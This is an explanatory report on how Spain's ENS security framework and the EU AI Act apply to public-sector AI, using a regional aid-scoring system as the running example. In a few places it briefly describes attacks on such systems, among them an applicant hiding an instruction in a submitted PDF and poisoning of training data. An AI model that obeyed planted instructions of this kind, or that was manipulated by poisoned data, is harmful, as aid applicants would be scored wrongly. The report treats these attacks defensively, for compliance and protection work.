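Two years is a long time between audits when attackers use AI, and the CCN's own response team has raised the problem. On 24 June 2026 it published BP/36, a guide to good practice against offensive AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cryptologic Centre adopted good practices against the offensive AI model*. The guide describes a "collapse of the vulnerability cycle", in which attackers can find and exploit a weakness at almost the same time. Stackscale's *Offensive AI forces companies to rethink continuous security* concludes from this that annual penetration tests and patches planned weeks ahead are no longer enough. Stackscale sells hosting, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It criticises organisations that have no check other than the annual test, but does not claim that the test is useless.

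Del Castillo (2026) has since reported in *Puede colapsar las defensas* that specialists and police officers expected the next 12 to 18 months to be decisive. In December, Huergo (2026) reported in *Richard Horne, experto en ciberseguridad* that Richard Horne of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned organisations they had "months, not years" to protect their systems against AI. These are expert warnings, not measurements, but if either timescale is right, a system certified today could face the worst of the threat before its next regular audit.

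The ENS does not rely on audits alone, and a body that waits for the auditor to find its weak points is in breach of it. Article 10 requires permanent assessment of the security of assets and continuous surveillance to detect unusual activity. Article 21 requires constant monitoring for newly identified vulnerabilities and faulty configurations, and Article 27 requires continuous improvement.

This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. None of these articles sets a deadline for fixing a weakness, and Article 10 requires a body to update its measures only "periodically". The surveillance measure makes penetration tests compulsory only at HIGH, so the region's MEDIUM system could pass its audit without one. Ordinary monitoring also checks for signs such as strange logins or unusual traffic, and an applicant who hides an instruction in a PDF produces neither.

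The formal authorisation that Article 21 of the decree requires as a safeguard may also take too long for a serious weakness, if it has to wait for the next meeting of a change committee. According to Stackscale, BP/36 recommends procedures that an organisation authorises in advance for critical scenarios. The region could satisfy Article 21 in the same way, by approving beforehand which emergency patches the system officer may install and when staff may cut off the agent's access.

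BP/36 also calls for a switch that stops an agent if it behaves abnormally. In a bought system, the supplier may control that switch, so the region should insist on having its own way to stop the agent, such as the power to revoke the agent's credentials for the tax records and the case files.

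## What the EU AI Act adds for high-risk systems

The ENS protects the information system around a model. For certain sensitive uses, the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also sets requirements for the AI itself, and a public body has to meet both sets of rules. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the main deadlines but didn't change the two articles most relevant here, Article 15 on cybersecurity and Article 26 on the duties of users. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

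### Is the system high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. Most high-risk public-sector systems qualify instead because their use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers certain uses in education, hiring, policing, migration, the courts and emergency calls. It also covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. The region's aid system fits this entry if the aid is essential. Help with rent surely is essential, but it is less clear whether a grant for new windows is.

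A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The region's tool scores applicants on their income and family circumstances, which is profiling, so it is high-risk even if it only prepares the caseworker's decision. A tool that only sorted attachments by type could be exempt, but its provider would still have to document the assessment and register the tool in an EU database. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) shortened the database entry.

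### Provider or deployer?

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The definition of a provider, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, expressly includes public authorities. The deployer is the body that uses the system.

The region that trained its own model is both the provider and the deployer. If it had bought a finished product, the software company would be the provider and the region would be the deployer. A region that commissions a custom system and launches it under its own name is the provider, even if its staff wrote none of the code.

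A deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or starts using an ordinary tool for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking aid applications with an office assistant. The original supplier must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. These duties, which the Omnibus spelled out, do not apply if the supplier had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A public body should check for such a clause before it builds on a general tool.

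The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its components. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. A region that builds its aid system on a downloaded open-weight language model therefore seems to need an agreement with a developer it has never dealt with, and it is unclear how this would work in practice.

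### High-risk and HIGH are different things

A system's ENS category depends on how much harm a security incident could do, while its AI Act class depends mainly on what the system is for, so neither can be worked out from the other.

The aid system, as first described, is high-risk under the AI Act but only MEDIUM under the ENS. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a regional service uses a translation tool for messages to people in shelters for victims of violence. The messages contain secret addresses, and a leak could get someone killed, so confidentiality is rated HIGH, which makes the whole system HIGH. The AI Act does not class the tool as high-risk, because Annex III does not list this kind of translation.

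The ENS category and the AI Act class can also change separately. When the region allows automatic refusals, the aid system moves from MEDIUM to HIGH under the ENS, but its AI Act class stays the same. A project team should record both results, with the reasons for each, and review them whenever the use changes.

The AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses it. The ENS has no such exclusion and covers classified systems. An intelligence service's model could therefore be subject to the strictest ENS measures but not to the AI Act. The exclusion only covers exclusive use, so if the interior ministry later used the same model to assess visa applications, the Act would apply to that use.

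### Article 15, clause by clause

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. A provider that tests a model only at launch would struggle to meet this requirement after several rounds of retraining.

Paragraphs 2 to 4 deal with measurement, accuracy and resilience to errors and faults. Machine learning researchers often treat accidental faults and deliberate attacks as one problem. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that both can cause unwanted changes in a model's outputs. The Act separates them, and paragraph 5 covers the attacks in three steps:

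- **Resilience.** The system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.
- **Proportion.** Technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. There is no catalogue like Annex II of the ENS decree, so the provider has to justify its own choices.
- **AI-specific weaknesses.** Where appropriate, the solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The paragraph names data poisoning, poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

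The phrase "unauthorised third parties" could be hard to interpret, because anyone may apply for aid. An applicant who hides an instruction in a PDF has permission to send documents but not to manipulate the result. AESIA reads the phrase broadly to include attacks by legitimate users as well as outsiders. This reading makes sense, since otherwise the article would not cover some of the easiest attacks on a public service. Prompt injection fits fairly well under inputs designed to cause a mistake, although paragraph 5 does not mention it by name.

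Article 15 therefore covers much of what the ENS catalogue misses, but the check on it is weaker because the provider of an aid system assesses its own compliance. The Omnibus text confirms that outside assessment bodies currently have a role in only one Annex III area, biometrics. The ENS requires an independent audit of the MEDIUM aid system, but nobody outside the provider has to test, before the model goes into service, whether a false application can poison it.

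### What the deployer must do

A region that buys its system still has its own duties. The table compares the duties in the European Commission's *Article 26* with the closest ENS rules.

| Subject | ENS | AI Act, Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping logs | The body sets its own retention period | At least six months, for automatic logs that the deployer controls |
| Monitoring | Intrusions, weaknesses and faulty configurations | The system's operation, following the provider's instructions |
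| Reporting incidents | To the CCN, if the impact is significant | To the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities, if the incident is serious |
| Stopping the system | Express power after an audit of a HIGH system finds serious faults | Duty to suspend use if following the instructions may present a risk |

One set of logs can serve both the ENS and the AI Act if it records what the AI did as well as who logged in. The six-month minimum may be too short, because an appeal can easily last longer. The region should keep logs long enough to cover its appeals, within the limits of data protection law. The minimum does not bind the region for logs that only its supplier controls, which is another reason to secure access to them by contract.

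Incident reporting is harder to combine across the AI Act and the ENS. Under the AI Act, a serious incident can include a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, even without an attack. If the model wrongly gives every single-parent family a lower score, the region may have to report it under the AI Act but not under the ENS. A stolen administrator password could require a report only under the ENS. If someone poisons the training data and families lose aid as a result, the region may need to report under both, so its incident procedure should list the contacts for each.

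Article 26 also bars a public authority from using a high-risk system that should be registered in the EU database but isn't. The region should use the tender to ask for proof of registration. It must also assign trained people to oversee the system and tell applicants that it uses AI to help decide their cases.

### Does an ENS certificate prove compliance with Article 15?

No. It can support the provider's case, but it does not create a legal presumption that the system complies.

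The current text of Article 42(2), in the European Commission's *Article 42*, presumes that high-risk AI systems meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if they have a certificate or statement of conformity under a scheme pursuant to Regulation (EU) 2019/881, the EU Cybersecurity Act. The Official Journal must have published the scheme's references, and the presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate or statement covers.

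The ENS does not meet the first condition because it is a national framework created by Spanish law, and Spain could not change this by amending its decree. The Cybersecurity Act, in the version consolidated by EUR-Lex (2025), defines a European certification scheme as one established at EU level and defines national schemes separately. The AI Act's own explanation suggests that a national scheme does not count merely because the Cybersecurity Act mentions it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122* bases the presumption on Article 54(3) of the Cybersecurity Act, which concerns certificates under European schemes.

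Even a European certificate may not help much. EUCC, the EU scheme for products, meets the first condition, but a certificate for the filter that screens applicants' documents would provide little evidence about the scoring model. The legal basis may also change. *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (European Commission, 2026), a proposal published in January, would repeal and replace the Cybersecurity Act. If it becomes law, buyers will need to check how Article 42(2) refers to the new text.

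The other route is the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Under Article 12 of that act (European Parliament and Council, *Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia*, 2024), a high-risk AI system complies with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and if the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity shows that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. The Omnibus added a matching rule to the AI Act as Article 42(3), but only to make the link easier to see.

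This route suits a product that a supplier sells and the region installs on its own servers. A system that the region builds for its own use is probably outside the Cyber Resilience Act, because nobody places it on the market. A tool offered only as an online service may be outside it too. When this route is available, the buyer should ask for the declaration and check that it covers Article 15, since a general statement about software security is not enough.

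ENS work is still useful without a presumption of conformity. AESIA's guide repeats the AI Act's point that providers should also consider the computing infrastructure beneath the AI, and ENS evidence is strongest for that infrastructure. The table below lists suggested ways to reuse this evidence.

| ENS evidence | Use for the AI Act | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Basis for choosing suitable protections | Attacks on training data and models, and harm to people's rights |
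| Inventory | List of what an attacker could target | Data sets, model versions, prompts and the people who can change them |
| Access controls | Evidence against tampering by outsiders and staff | Tests of what an ordinary applicant can do |
| Change records | Evidence of consistency over time | Test results before and after each retraining |
| Logs | Monitoring and the six-month rule | Model version, inputs and retrieved documents |
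| Audit report | Independent evidence about the infrastructure | Attack tests on the model itself |

If a supplier is the provider, it needs this evidence for its own technical documentation. The contract should specify which ENS documents the region will share, because a full risk analysis would also help an attacker.

### AESIA's guide 11

The most detailed Spanish advice on Article 15 is AESIA's guide 11, dated 10 December 2025. It came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a pilot in which companies worked through the Act's requirements with public authorities and expert advisers. The guide is not binding. It offers recommendations until European standards are ready, and it sorts them into five groups:

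1. **Level and consistency of cybersecurity.** The provider plans security from the design stage, involves the data protection officer, names people to follow up the measures and sets a minimum frequency for audits.
2. **Resistance to altered use.** The provider lists the system's assets and everyone who works with them, then builds a model of the threats to each asset.
3. **Security of data.** The controls include keeping data sources under version control, looking for unusual records and rejecting new data that makes the model less accurate.
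4. **Protection against adversarial attacks.** The provider considers how someone could use inputs to mislead the model or extract information from it.
5. **Attacks on flaws in the system.** The provider looks for defects in the model or its integration that an attacker could exploit.

The third group is useful because it is specific. For example, AESIA warns against automatically deleting unusual records, since some may be valid. In an aid system, those records could belong to a very large family or to someone whose income suddenly disappeared. A team that removed them to prevent data poisoning could make the model worse for the people who most need help.

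One of the guide's two running examples is an automatic system for granting aid, much like the region's. The provider is a start-up, and the state administration gives it ten years of fully anonymised decisions to train the system on. The start-up lists its data, model, software libraries and documents, and records in a matrix which staff can access each one. The public body installs the system on its own servers. Caseworkers receive the manual and training in AI security, while IT staff receive the configuration instructions. AESIA suggests adapting the training for small local authorities.

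The example realistically shows how little a small company can do, but the start-up weakens its security by sharing its access matrix with the whole organisation on an internal wiki. An attacker who got into one employee's account could see from the matrix whom to target next. Under the ENS, the region would do better to limit such a document to those who need it.

The guide's opening pages list ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 27017 for cloud services as its base standards. Its data controls also refer to ISO and to the US standard NIST 800-53, and it recommends threat lists from OWASP, a software security organisation. These parts do not mention the ENS, so a public body has to match the recommendations to ENS measures itself. This is awkward for a Spanish guide whose example is set in the public sector.

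AESIA also said it would update the guide once the Omnibus was approved. The Omnibus was approved in July 2026, so public bodies should look for a newer edition before relying on this one.

### The European standard is still a draft

A provider can also gain a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard, a European standard whose reference the Official Journal has published for that purpose. The candidate for AI cybersecurity is prEN 18282. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from CEN, the European standards body, the draft opened for comment on 7 May 2026 and was not yet harmonised. The German consultation closed on 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from DIN, Germany's standards institute. A provider can use the draft for planning but gains no presumption of conformity from it.

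The draft European standard covers AI-specific security but not conventional cybersecurity, according to another DIN entry. It could therefore complement the ENS, which is stronger on conventional cybersecurity. A public body might one day use an ENS audit for its servers and accounts, and the European standard for the model and its data.

Another standard, EN 304 223, is already available. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that the standard sets baseline security requirements from design to the end of a system's life. It may be a sensible reference for a tender, but its publication as a European standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

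### Dates, existing systems and fines

The requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III, including public aid, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and unprepared national authorities.

For systems already in service before the relevant date, the requirements normally apply only if the design changes significantly after that date. If the systems are intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must in any case take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030. If the region launches its aid system in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes, it could have until then to comply, 32 months longer than for a system launched in December. If it makes a significant change in 2028, it loses the remaining extra time.

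The AI Act's extra time creates an incentive to keep an old model unchanged, even when a new design would resist attacks better. The ENS has no equivalent pause, so the region must still manage updates and risks in the meantime. Moving an unchanged model to another cloud might trigger an additional ENS audit without ending the extra time, because the AI Act rule depends on the system's design.

A provider or deployer that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, the next size up. The Act lets each country decide how far authorities can fine public bodies. Spanish data protection law generally exempts public administrations from fines and relies on formal findings and corrective orders. Spain could take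 the same approach to AI, but a private supplier would still risk a fine. For the region, an order to stop using the system might be more serious than a fine.

### How Madrid tried to fit the two together

A regional bill in Madrid shows how hard it is to write the ENS and the AI Act into one law. The Comunidad de Madrid's *Informe de adecuación sobre el Borrador del Anteproyecto de Ley* (26 February 2026) compares the draft of LADIA, a law on digital administration and AI, with the ENS, the AI Act and other security rules.

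The review objects to weak wording about the ENS. Under one article, the region sets its security policy "taking into account" the rules, although the ENS is compulsory. The review accepts only firm phrases such as "in accordance with". The objection is more about clarity than legal force, since the ENS binds Madrid whatever the regional law says. But an official who reads only the regional law could think compliance is optional.

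On AI, the review finds that the draft has a sound general principle of security but lacks the AI Act's specific requirements for high-risk systems. It proposes a separate article with these main duties:

- A security risk analysis before any AI system goes into use, covering threats such as poisoned data and manipulated outputs.
- Management under the ENS for AI systems that process personal data or support essential services.
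- Robustness tests, detection of anomalies, logs and continuous monitoring for high-risk or high-impact systems.
- Proof of security from suppliers, plus a contractual duty to report and manage incidents jointly.
- Backups and a safe way to disconnect AI that supports essential services.

This is a good model for other regions because it puts attacks on AI into the same risk process as ordinary security. However, the proposed article does not separate the duties of providers from those of deployers, so a department might not realise that it had become the provider by commissioning a system. The article would also have public bodies report incidents to the regional response team and cybersecurity agency, but it does not mention the AI Act's requirement to report them to the provider and the market surveillance authorities.

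The draft law would also require the regional cybersecurity agency to authorise every new information system in advance. The review criticises this rule for lacking deadlines and assessment criteria. If Madrid keeps it, the application form could include the ENS category, the AI Act class and the provider's name, so the agency would see all three before the system went live.
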